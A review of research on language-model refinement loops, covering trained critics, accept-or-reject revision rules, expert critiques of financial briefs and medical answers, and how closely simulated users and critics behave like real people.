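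These results, in per cent, are for CodeContests with Qwen2.5-Coder as the refiner. Its first drafts solved 7.9% of the problems. Xie and colleagues report changes as shares of all problems, and the repair and break rates are calculated from those shares by division.

| Critic | Wrong drafts repaired, one round | Correct drafts broken, one round | Solved after one round | Solved after five rounds |
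|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 2.5 | 23.1 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 26.1 | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| Trained critic | 5.1 | 10.8 | 11.8 | 16.2 |

In the first round, the trained critic's feedback led to no more repairs than GPT-4o's, and its advantage came from breaking far fewer correct drafts. The break rates are based on few programs because few first drafts were correct, but the trained critic's lower rate is consistent with its advantage growing over five rounds.

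If the trained critic's first-round rates stayed constant, the two-rate equation would predict scores of 15.0% after two rounds, 17.8% after three and 22.0% after five. The actual scores were 14.2%, 15.2% and 16.2%, so the gains shrank faster than predicted. This may be partly because the loop ended whenever the critic judged a program correct, so wrong programs that passed this check were not revised again.

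Xie and colleagues correctly describe the five-round result as a relative improvement of 106.1%, but the gain is 8.4 percentage points from a very low start. The critic also raised GPT-4o's score as a refiner from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds, whereas GPT-4o's own critiques left it at 20.6%. Gains elsewhere were smaller. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer programming problems, GPT-4o did better over five rounds with the untrained Qwen critic (35.5%) than with the trained one (34.1%). All these models are now old, and the method needs an automatic test to supply the reward. Essays and letters have no such test.

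### What newer models do with feedback

The strongest models of 2026 have largely overcome the problem on simple requirements that a program can check. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested 19 models on three kinds of writing task, with 480 cases of each. Length tasks called for an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases. Word-placement tasks required particular words in particular positions. Combined tasks set a number of sentences together with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the refiner had up to eight revisions. A selection of the results, as the percentage of cases in which one draft met every requirement:

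| Refiner | Length | Word placement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1 | 54.8 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did about as well on average as several much newer models. Better first drafts don't explain this, because when it and three other small models revised the same drafts to meet a length requirement, its success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than theirs. When models improved also depended on the task. Several kept improving on length into the last rounds, while most gains in word placement came early.

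Some failures were specific to one model. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, typically left the word count unchanged whether the program's feedback was to cut ten words or add twenty. Across all the tasks, failing refiners often returned an exact copy of an earlier draft, and runs in which this had happened were much less likely to recover. Final success did not reliably improve when Jiang, Liu and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation, whose old drafts might encourage copying, and kept only the current draft and its feedback.

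Counting words is a long way from revising a report, where a change in one place can easily damage another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, studied five deep research agents, which are systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. A model played the user and asked for one thing that the rubric required and the report lacked. The agents supplied it 90% to 94% of the time. In the same revision, however, they lowered the score on 24% to 39% of the criteria that the report had already met at least in part. (The range of 16% to 28% in the paper's summary averages in requests about format and a bare request to reflect and revise.)

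The loss can easily outweigh the gain. If a report covers 14 of 20 criteria and the user asks for a fifteenth, a break rate of 30% means about four of the original 14 get worse. Four of the five agents covered less of the rubric after such a request on all three of the study's question sets. Neither extensive changes to the prompt nor a separate revision agent solved the problem. The agents ran on models from 2025, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, so current models may be more careful. Some of the apparent breakage could also come from a model judge that grades similar passages differently from one draft to the next.

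Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much feedback adds to what a refiner would fix anyway. They planted a single error in good answers to difficult questions, for example by swapping a cause with its effect, and asked two refiners for an improved version. These are the percentages in which the revision fixed the error:

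| What the refiner is told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a request to improve | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| That there is a problem | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample, and the paper's text gives slightly lower figures for Qwen3-8B than its table does. The stronger refiner finds most planted errors by itself, so critiques help it less. Comments from real users were harder to act on. Gemini resolved 89% of them, compared with 70% when it revised without seeing the comment. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% with the comment and 26% without it.

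### Keeping a revision only if it is better

One way to prevent breakage is to compare each revision with the draft it would replace and reject the revision if it is worse. *LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) compared three such rules, mainly on translation. Google's PaLM 2 revised the drafts. The critic, a model trained on human annotations, listed the location, type and severity of each error, and the researchers converted this list into a score.

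The first rule always accepts the revision. Quality peaked after one or two rounds and could then fluctuate. A greedy rule accepts only a revision that scores higher, which prevents any decline in the score but can leave the loop stuck at a draft that no single revision improves. The third rule, simulated annealing, takes its name from the slow cooling of metal. It always accepts a better revision and sometimes accepts a worse one, with a probability that falls over time. For a current draft $y$ and a revision $c$ with scores $s(y)$ and $s(c)$,

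$$p(\text{accept})=\min\left(1,\;e^{\frac{s(c)-s(y)}{nT}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is a constant, which Xu and colleagues set to 4, and $T$ is the temperature, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round. Suppose a minor error lowers the score by one point and a major one by five, the weights they used when testing the critic. In the first round, the rule would accept a revision with one extra minor error 73% of the time and one with an extra major error 21% of the time. By the tenth round, those chances fall to 45% and 2%. The loop can therefore accept a worse draft early on that leads to a better one, but in later rounds it mostly rejects worse drafts.

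After five rounds of revision, professional bilinguals preferred the annealed English-to-German translations to the always-accept ones in 38% of cases, and the reverse in 24%. They preferred the annealed translations to the greedy ones in 31% of cases, and the reverse in 22%. They rated the rest equal. These gains are moderate. Human judgment matters here because the critic that wrote the comments also supplied the scores for accepting revisions, and selecting revisions this way over many rounds can raise the critic's scores while quality falls.

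The two-rate account indicates how good the comparison has to be. Let the rule accept a repaired draft with probability $\alpha$ and a newly broken one with probability $\beta$. The limit becomes

$$\frac{\alpha\,p_{cw}}{\alpha\,p_{cw}+\beta\,(1-p_{cc})}.$$

In the invented example, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.3$ raise the limit from 80% to 92.3%. If the judge can't tell the two cases apart, $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and the limit stays at 80%, though the loop takes longer to reach it.

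Current judges are quite good at telling which of two texts contains an error when little else differs between them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each original answer with a copy containing a planted error, and it picked the original 97% to 99% of the time. It did much worse when comparing two revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, where only the one written with feedback had fixed the error. It chose the fixed version 54.6% of the time, and only 34% of the time when the feedback came from real users. The revisions differed in style as well as substance, and the judge favored stylistic changes. An accept-or-reject rule is therefore probably safer with a refiner that makes small edits than with one that rewrites the whole text.

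The judge also made more mistakes on errors that the model needed feedback to fix. Gemini 3 Flash, judging Qwen3-8B's revisions, chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time when the model could repair the error without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when it could repair the error only with feedback. A rule that relies on such a judge is therefore most likely to discard a correct revision when the critique supplied information the model lacked. Showing the judge the critique may help. When it saw instructions for the fix and judged whether a revision followed them, its agreement with human annotators was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.24 for comments from real users, which often don't specify what a correct answer would be.

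## Refinement guided by human experts

In the Microsoft project on financial briefs, Ling and colleagues used a method they call Subject Matter Expert Critique (SME-C). Several professionals each comment briefly on a draft, a language model condenses the comments, and a refiner revises the draft. The briefs analyze listed companies, and firms use them to assess customers, competitors and investments.

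Three web-connected chatbots, which the paper does not name, each answered 520 questions about such companies. Professionals compared the three answers to a question side by side and picked the best for content, for format and overall. They then wrote what they liked about their overall favourite and what would improve it, and noted whether the question was relevant to their own jobs. In a pilot, 107 people reviewed answers to 101 questions, and another 304 people then reviewed answers to the other 419. Each person was given ten questions and paid $15. Collecting the 3,853 critiques took 21 days, and each question received between 3 and 11.

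### From critiques to two revisions

The researchers joined the critiques for each question into one bulleted list and replaced phrases such as "Response B" with a neutral placeholder. A language model then reduced the list to themes, some to preserve and some to change. The model also added points of its own, often listing comparisons with competitors or earlier years as marks of a good brief even where nobody had asked for them. The refiner therefore worked from a mixture of the professionals' preferences and the model's additions.

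For the critique-based revision, the refiner had to keep everything the professionals praised, leave the formatting alone unless someone wanted it changed, and carry out every concrete suggestion. It could use its own knowledge when a suggestion required facts missing from the draft.

For the vote-based revision, the refiner saw which answer had won and which had lost, but no comments. Ling and colleagues describe this as inferring the critique from the votes, but they prompt the refiner to do so only when it revises a losing answer, which it must compare with the winner. For a winning answer, they prompt it to add industry standards and best practices while preserving the answer's strengths. A refiner could do that without knowing about the votes, and the researchers later tested only winning answers.

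### How other professionals rated the revisions

Another 100 professionals compared 50 winning answers with the two revisions of each, without knowing which version was which. They rated each version from 1 to 10, giving 500 sets of ratings, or about ten per question.

| | Original | Critique-based | Vote-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 |
| Standard deviation of ratings | 2.09 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
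| Questions on which this version rated highest | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| "No further improvement needed", among raters who liked this version best | 42% | 52% | 41% |

Both revisions scored significantly higher than the original (adjusted p ≤ 0.0012), and they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.70). The gain is modest, at less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the original was still the best version on 18 of the 50 questions. The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55). The significance test also treats the 500 sets of ratings as independent, although each person gave five of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest.

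The critique-based revisions were better organised and had more detail specific to the company. They also changed summaries and tables more often, which many of the professionals had requested. The vote-based revisions were better at cutting. One reduced a 1,643-word answer, which included a digression on corporate vision, to 478 words, while the critique-based version kept much of the digression. Cutting is hard when the refiner must keep whatever anyone praised. But both prompts limited changes in length to 20%, so this cut, the vote-based refiner's best-known success, violated its instructions.

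### One question from critique to rating

One question was about T-Mobile US's average profit margin over the past five years. The first chatbot listed the margins by year with a formula, and the second gave approximate figures. The third gave a table that also included gross margin and EBITDA margin, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. All nine professionals chose the table. A vice-president of IT at a financial firm wanted the latest year first and a chart under the table. A business development manager wanted figures for 2025, or at least a projection.

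Ten new raters gave this answer only 5.7, although it had been the unanimous choice over two others. They gave the vote-based revision 7.8 and the critique-based one 8.3, and seven of the ten preferred the critique-based version. A finance director preferred it because it explained what had moved this company's margins rather than the industry's. A finance vice-president preferred the vote-based version for its visual map of the trend.

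The case shows how hard it is to trace an improvement to a critique. Ling and colleagues print two of the nine critiques, and neither includes a question about what drove the margins, though one of the other seven may. One of the two includes a request for a chart, but the trend map that won praise came from a refiner that was given no comments. That refiner also achieved 2.1 of the 2.6 points gained. The ratings don't establish that the margins were correct. Ling and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit tasks that need precise figures unless someone checks the figures separately, and a question about an average profit margin needs a precise figure.

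### How much of the gain came from the critiques

The study did not include a refiner told only to improve the answer, which it would have needed to measure what the critiques added. The vote-based revision is the closest substitute. If it is a fair one, the written critiques added 0.04 points, and the rest of the improvement came from a capable model rewriting a decent draft. The substitute is imperfect because the refiner could also draw on the losing answers.

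In studies that included unguided rewriting, it accounted for much of the improvement. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), four rounds of generic revision raised a model judge's score for patent drafts from 5.43 to 6.33, compared with 6.71 when the refiner saw the judge's report. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that comments from ordinary users did add something beyond what a strong refiner fixed unprompted. Experts' comments can reasonably be expected to do the same, but SME-C doesn't measure this. The study also didn't include a simulated expert, so it doesn't show whether one would have done as well. Answering that requires experiments that compare human and model feedback directly.

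The choice of questions also favoured the method, because the 50 used were those with the most agreement, each with at least eight votes for the same answer. In the pilot, only 25 of 101 questions had an answer that won more than 60% of the votes. Where professionals disagree, their critiques may conflict, and condensing them means choosing a side or blurring the difference. The researchers also ran only one round of revision, so it is unknown whether a second would have helped.

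Ling and colleagues call their participants "semi-expert", meaning people who regularly read or write business briefs but may not specialise in the question. In 29% of the final evaluations, the rater said the question did not apply to their work. The gain from the critique-based revision was smaller in those evaluations, at 0.29 points compared with 0.53 in the others. Specialists in the topic might therefore value such revisions more, although they might also find more errors in them.

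### Why weak drafts seemed to gain the most

Across the 50 questions, the original draft's rating had a correlation of −0.90 with the gain from revision. The weakest drafts gained up to four points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 on average. Ling and colleagues conclude that a system should refine only drafts below some quality threshold.

Part of this pattern would appear even if revision did nothing, because an unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This effect is called regression to the mean. Suppose every original and every revision deserves a 7. With only ten or so raters per question, some originals will average 7.8 because they happened to suit those raters, and others will average 6.2. Their revisions will average around 7, so the high-scoring originals will seem to lose 0.8 points and the low-scoring ones to gain 0.8.

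The calculation makes the effect more visible because the original's rating enters it twice, as the starting quality and again, with a minus sign, in the gain. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) separates this arithmetical link from the noise in the ratings themselves. Let $O$ be the original's average rating on a question and $R$ the revision's. If $O$ and $R$ vary equally from question to question and their correlation is $\rho$, then

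$$\operatorname{corr}(O,\,R-O)=-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

In the invented case only luck separates the ratings, so $\rho=0$ and the correlation is −0.71.

The reported −0.90 is stronger than that. If the two averages varied equally, it would require $\rho=-0.62$, meaning that better originals led to clearly worse revisions, which is hard to believe. More likely, the revised answers varied less in quality than the originals, so revision did even them out somewhat. The smaller standard deviations of the revised ratings fit this explanation.

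A cleaner check is to correlate the gain with the average of the two scores instead of the first score alone. *Fisher-Rao Distance Detects Shifts in Kinematic Profiles under Cognitive Load* (2026), a study of human movement, uses this check because the correlation is negative only if the spread of scores has shrunk. Ling and colleagues do not report it. The 2.2-point loss among the top-rated originals deserves the most caution, since the highest ratings are more likely to be high partly by luck and a score near 10 has little room to rise. Ling and colleagues' advice to leave strong drafts alone may still be right, since revision can make good drafts worse.

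### Doctors and teachers over several rounds

Three other studies had professionals give feedback more than once. All used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the errors they found are a poor guide to what current models get wrong. The professionals' requests are probably less dated.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons wrote some answers from scratch, edited some drafts by hand, and revised others only by instructing the model. When they could only give instructions, they asked for changes to 51 of the 144 drafts and gave 134 instructions, an average of 2.6 per revised answer and a maximum of seven. Long drafts needed several rounds because, as one surgeon said, "I can't give instructions at one go."

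Other surgeons rated the answers blind and found the instructed ones more accurate, more complete and safer than those written from scratch. But 93 of the 144 drafts were left unchanged, so these ratings mostly reflect the quality of GPT-4o's first drafts.

In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded seven mathematics teachers using ChatGPT to adapt textbook problems to their pupils' interests. After the first request, the teachers sent 415 more prompts for 143 problems, or about three per problem. Many of these prompts corrected details that someone who knows twelve-year-olds would notice. One teacher objected to a problem about buying curtain rods, which ChatGPT changed to posters, and another pointed out that you can't have half a coin.

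The pupils were not very impressed with the revised problems, rating them 2.51 out of 5 on average for interest and for closeness to their own interests. They did not rate unrevised problems for comparison, so the teachers' changes may still have helped. Pupils often wanted more specific references to popular culture than the teachers had chosen, so even a human expert can be an imperfect stand-in for the reader.

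Expert feedback can also guide changes to the prompt that produces the drafts. In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to suggest questions that patients could ask about their laboratory results. Three family doctors rated the questions, and the researchers used their feedback to rewrite the prompt, so that each correction applied to every later patient. In the first round, some questions wrongly linked insulin to a thyroid hormone. The new prompt told GPT-4o to focus on abnormal results and relate them to the patient's diagnoses and medicines.

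The average rating for clinical appropriateness rose from 3.98 to 4.41 out of 5 on the same three patients, although one doctor rated the second round slightly lower. A third version of the prompt, with examples of good and bad questions, did not significantly change any measure, so most of the benefit came early, as with revisions of a single draft.

### What experts write, and what they leave out

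The critiques in SME-C were short. Suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words, 9.5% were blank, and another 23% had five words or fewer. Praise averaged 15 words. In the pilot, the most common requests were for better section headings (20% of evaluations), summaries or tables (18%) and sources (13%). Few of these requests require knowledge of finance. The survey may have encouraged them by showing answers side by side, which Ling and colleagues acknowledge draws attention to layout.

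The eye surgeons, who were answering for patients, concentrated on content. Across the drafts they changed by hand or by instruction, they made 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 rewordings. One draft told patients to fast for six hours before the operation, when two were enough. Another wrongly denied that cataract surgery involves a needle in the eye. One surgeon rewrote that answer to say that it does, while another only told the model to remove the first sentence. His instruction removed the false statement, but even a refiner that followed it perfectly would leave the patient's question unanswered.

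An expert's silence is also hard to interpret. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in advice that they could do so after one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". A refiner that keeps everything the critic didn't mention will keep such advice, and a developer who uses the critiques to build a proxy could mistake it for the expert's own view.

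Experts also disagree with one another. In He and colleagues' second round, two of the family doctors considered 97% and 98% of the questions clinically valid, but the third accepted only 71%. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and around 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It never exceeded 0.30, and several values were negative. These estimates are very uncertain with only three raters, but they provide no evidence that the doctors shared a standard for the prompt to meet.

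Some disagreement is a matter of taste or circumstance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort critical feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user may want a pasta recipe to be vegan, but her comment shouldn't change the recipe for everyone. Pooling critiques from ten professionals, as SME-C does, helps filter out such preferences, but is less suitable when the text has to satisfy one particular expert.

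### What a critique costs

Ling and colleagues estimate that an expert needs two to four hours to write an answer. Five-minute critiques save less time than that suggests, because each question had about seven to ten critics. At the reported pace of ten questions in 20 to 30 minutes, the critics together spent 14 to 30 minutes of professional time on each question, which is roughly 4 to 17 times less than writing an answer takes, if the estimate for writing is right. At $1.50 per critique, their pay comes to about $10 to $15 per question. However, the results aren't equivalent, because an expert who writes an answer has normally checked its facts, and nobody in SME-C had to do so.

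The time saving can disappear for short texts. The eye surgeons took 85 seconds on average to revise an answer through instructions, compared with 52 seconds to write one from scratch. They still rated instructing as the least demanding of the three methods. It also produced much longer answers, about 350 characters compared with 90, so the extra half-minute may have made the answers more complete, although the surgeons often thought the short version would serve patients better.

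## How a human critic is simulated and how closely it behaves like one

A proxy is far cheaper than a person. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about ten cents on each conversation between a chatbot and their best simulated users, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 on each one with a paid participant. The saving is useful only if the proxy responds to a draft roughly as the expert would, which depends on the information it has about the expert. Developers can give it a description of the expert's role, a record of what the expert has written, or the answer to the task, or they can train it on real people's messages.

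Most of the comparisons below between simulated and real people involve customers, chatbot users and pupils rather than experts. They are still relevant because a simulated critic has to react to a draft as a particular person would, just as these simulated people have to react to an assistant's reply.

### A persona prompt

The simplest proxy, like the simulated tomato grower, is a model given a sentence or two describing whom to play. Everything else comes from what the model learned about such people in training. Its critiques can therefore include the advice growers usually give, but not what a particular grower has noticed in thirty years of talking to customers.

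A more detailed persona doesn't necessarily make a simulated user more realistic. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real conversations with chatbots and had simulated users pursue the same tasks. Some simulators were told only to be "a human user", while others got a persona to suit the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. All three models wrote more than that with the generic persona, and more still with the specific one. Gemma 3 went from 309 words to 412, GPT-4o mini from 418 to 524, and GPT-5.2 from 659 to 2,102. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than real users and revealed more about their relationships and plans.

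These results resemble those of the earlier experiment in which telling Gemma to review as an expert mostly made its reviews more elaborate. A persona describes who is speaking but not how much that person would bother to write, which the model seems to overestimate.

### A profile or a record of past comments

A profile describes one person, based on what she has written. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o read a real user's conversation and extract what she understood about a mathematics problem or wanted from a document. GPT-4o also described her style using more than 25 attributes, such as message length, grammar and the way she gave feedback. For *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise up to 20 of a person's earliest posts.

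Profiles clearly change how simulated users write. In Dou and colleagues' tutoring conversations, real users wrote 15.5 words per message, while a simulated user wrote 89.5 without a profile and 23.5 with the best-performing one. For document writing, real users wrote 32.6 words per message, and the simulated user wrote 123.9 without a profile and 58.2 with the best-performing one. But the more information a profile contained, the less reliably the model followed the parts about how the person interacts.

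A proxy with a profile can draw on what the person has said, but its output on anything else is a guess. A file of a lawyer's past comments would show what she keeps objecting to, but little about how she would judge a kind of letter she has never reviewed. The file would also omit anything she let pass without comment, as the eye surgeon let pass the advice about washing hair.

### Privileged information and the human coach

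Developers can also give the proxy privileged information and tell it not to reveal it to the refiner. The critic in *Feedback Friction* has the correct answer, and the critic in *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) has a rubric for each prompt, though its comments are used to train the refiner.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, describe a carefully worded version. Their agent, which runs on GPT-5.2, works through a series of training tasks and saves notes for later ones. When a training run fails or gets stuck, a mentor, played by Claude Opus 4.7, reads the task, the agent's steps, the sign of failure, the checker's verdict and the existing notes. Its instructions are to behave like an "experienced human coach rather than an oracle". It must not give final answers, complete code or shortcuts for the task at hand. Instead it has to explain:

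- what the agent was trying to do
- where the agent left the right path
- why this caused the failure
- what general principle to remember
- which evidence or check to put first in similar tasks

If the first tomato draft had failed a test, an oracle might comment, "The pot is waterlogged, so tell her to stop watering." A coach might write, "You recommended a remedy before you knew the cause. When a symptom can come from too much or too little of something, first check which it is." The coach's comment leaves the refiner more work, but it would also help with the next gardener's question.

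The mentor raised the agent's later success rate from 53.5% to 67.2% on knowledge work, from 53.9% to 61.5% on software engineering, from 61.5% to 64.1% on programming and from 26.2% to 27.7% on information retrieval. The rate on mathematics stayed at 47%. These percentages are consistent with gains of eight tasks out of 58, two out of 26, one out of 39 and one out of 65. Only the knowledge-work gain is large enough to take very seriously, though a language model graded the work in that domain.

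Tang and colleagues call this simulated human feedback, but they didn't compare the mentor with a human coach. Their prompt limits what the mentor may write, but simulating a coach would also require limiting the information the mentor has. A coach reading a failed run might blame the wrong step or object to one that was fine. The mentor can make mistakes too, but it has the checker's result to work from.

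A critic that is banned from revealing the answer can also give away information indirectly. If it knows the answer, it can question only the wrong steps, and the refiner can infer that the others are right. A person without the answer would sometimes question a correct step, so the refiner could infer less from the steps she didn't question.

An experiment in which the critic has the answer therefore measures how well the refiner could do if its critic always knew what the test would count as a fault. The result is an upper bound on what a human critic could achieve on the same test, but only an approximate one, because a person might explain a fault better than the model does. In Yen and colleagues' domain-knowledge tasks, a critic with the rubric led to about twice as many repairs as one without it. An expert who knows the field but hasn't read the rubric would probably fall between the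 two, but the experiment doesn't measure where.

However, hidden information is unrealistic only if the person being simulated wouldn't have it when she read the draft. A simulated airline customer, for example, needs to know which flight she wants to change, because a real customer would know.

### A model trained on what people wrote

The methods so far do not change the model's parameters. Wu and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on text written by real people. Their collection contains 216,000 responses from 26,000 users, including comments on news videos, book reviews, opinions on strangers' personal dilemmas, replies to political blogs, work emails and messages to chatbots.

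A model that simulates a person is usually trained to reproduce each response word for word. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained this way picks up tone and emojis but often takes the opposite side from the real person. Wording can mislead the model because someone who dislikes a plan may write "bad idea" one day and a sarcastic compliment the next.

HumanLM therefore learns to predict what shapes a person's response, which Wu and colleagues describe with six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication (for example, whether the person argues directly or asks questions).

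1. The program picks one dimension, such as stance. The model reads the post and the person's profile and writes several guesses at her stance.
2. A judge, GPT-5 mini, compares the guesses with what she really wrote and scores each from 0 to 1.
3. The scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, which also rewards complete responses that express what the real one did.
4. In use, the model first reasons about the person's likely beliefs, feelings and so on, and then writes a response.

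Such a proxy can learn patterns that nobody thought to put in a prompt. To simulate a particular person, it still depends on that person's profile. The chatbot messages had no user profiles because the data didn't identify users precisely enough.

HumanLM matches real responses better than the alternatives do, but the scores are low. On a measure of how well a simulated response matches the attitudes and points in the real one, it averaged 13.2%, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model and 10.4% for the best alternative. On the chatbot messages, which are closest to feedback on a draft, it scored 6.1%, compared with 5.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

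Wu and colleagues had 111 online workers write a response to a Reddit post and then rate how similar three models' simulated versions were to their own. HumanLM's version received the highest rating 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models, and averaged 6.5 out of 10. The paper gives two figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share of participants who found HumanLM's response mostly or almost the same as theirs, so the exact share is uncertain.

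### Simulated customers beside real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared proxies with people on a much larger scale. They used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. In each of its 165 tasks, the customer has a goal, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle, and the agent must handle the request under an airline's or shop's rules. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer instead, split into three groups that each covered all the tasks. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

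Their User-Sim Index combines six scores. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives at once, how she handles doubt and clarification, and how she reacts to errors. Each of these covers several features, such as the share of polite messages. If a feature has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

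For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 47.6. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 6.7. The score for each kind of behaviour is the mean of its feature scores, and the researchers call the four means $D_1$ to $D_4$.

Another score compares how often the agent succeeded. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bins by difficulty and calculated the calibration error

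$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and the two $\hat p$ are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The last score, Eval, is 100 minus the average gap between the simulator's and people's ratings of the agent, as a percentage of the rating scale. The index is the mean of all six:

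$$\text{USI}=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+(1-\text{ECE})\times100+\text{Eval}}{6}.$$

A selection of the results follows. The row for people shows how well the three human groups matched one another.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Errors | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
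| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.2 | 76.9 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 74.1 | 0.129 | 66.0 |
| HumanLM, opinion version | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest index of all 31. The version of HumanLM tested had been trained on Reddit comments, and it scored low when it had to pursue a customer's goal over several turns, which shows how poorly training on one kind of message can carry over to another. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating people.

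The simulators were too cooperative. They tended to begin with a full name, email address and order number, whereas a person might write only that she needed help with a return. When things went wrong, people complained that it was ridiculous, while GPT-4o politely tried something else. It changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. This probably made the agent's job easier. As the agent, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8%.

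The simulated people were also too positive. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. It rated whether the agent had completed the task slightly more strictly, by 0.15 points. In a feedback loop, such a critic might notice a missing requirement but not that a reader would find the text tiresome.

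Describing these differences to the model didn't fix them. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new persona prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. Some features became more humanlike, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

The study's limits affect how to read the index. The human participants were role-playing too, and a customer who has really lost money may be angrier than someone paid to play one. The behaviour scores compare averages, so a simulator could score well without resembling any individual customer. Many of the features are based on word counts, which don't show whether a complaint was justified.

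### Some people are easier to simulate than others

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked which people a simulated customer resembles. They chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each participant did four tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

The choice of simulator affected the agent's success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

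To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues grouped the 18 tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. Three tasks fell at each of the six levels, from no successes to five. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of attempts, close to the simulated average of 50% (the levels run evenly from 0% to 100%). The results differed more within individual levels. With people, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0% at those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

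Regression to the mean may explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% still fails all five runs about a third of the time. It doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%. The agent averaged 67.8% with the GPT-4o customer across all the retail tasks, so repeating the simulation should, if anything, have raised the 60%. But each level contains just three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the difference.

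The simulated customer stood in better for some groups than for others:

| Participants | Agent's success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
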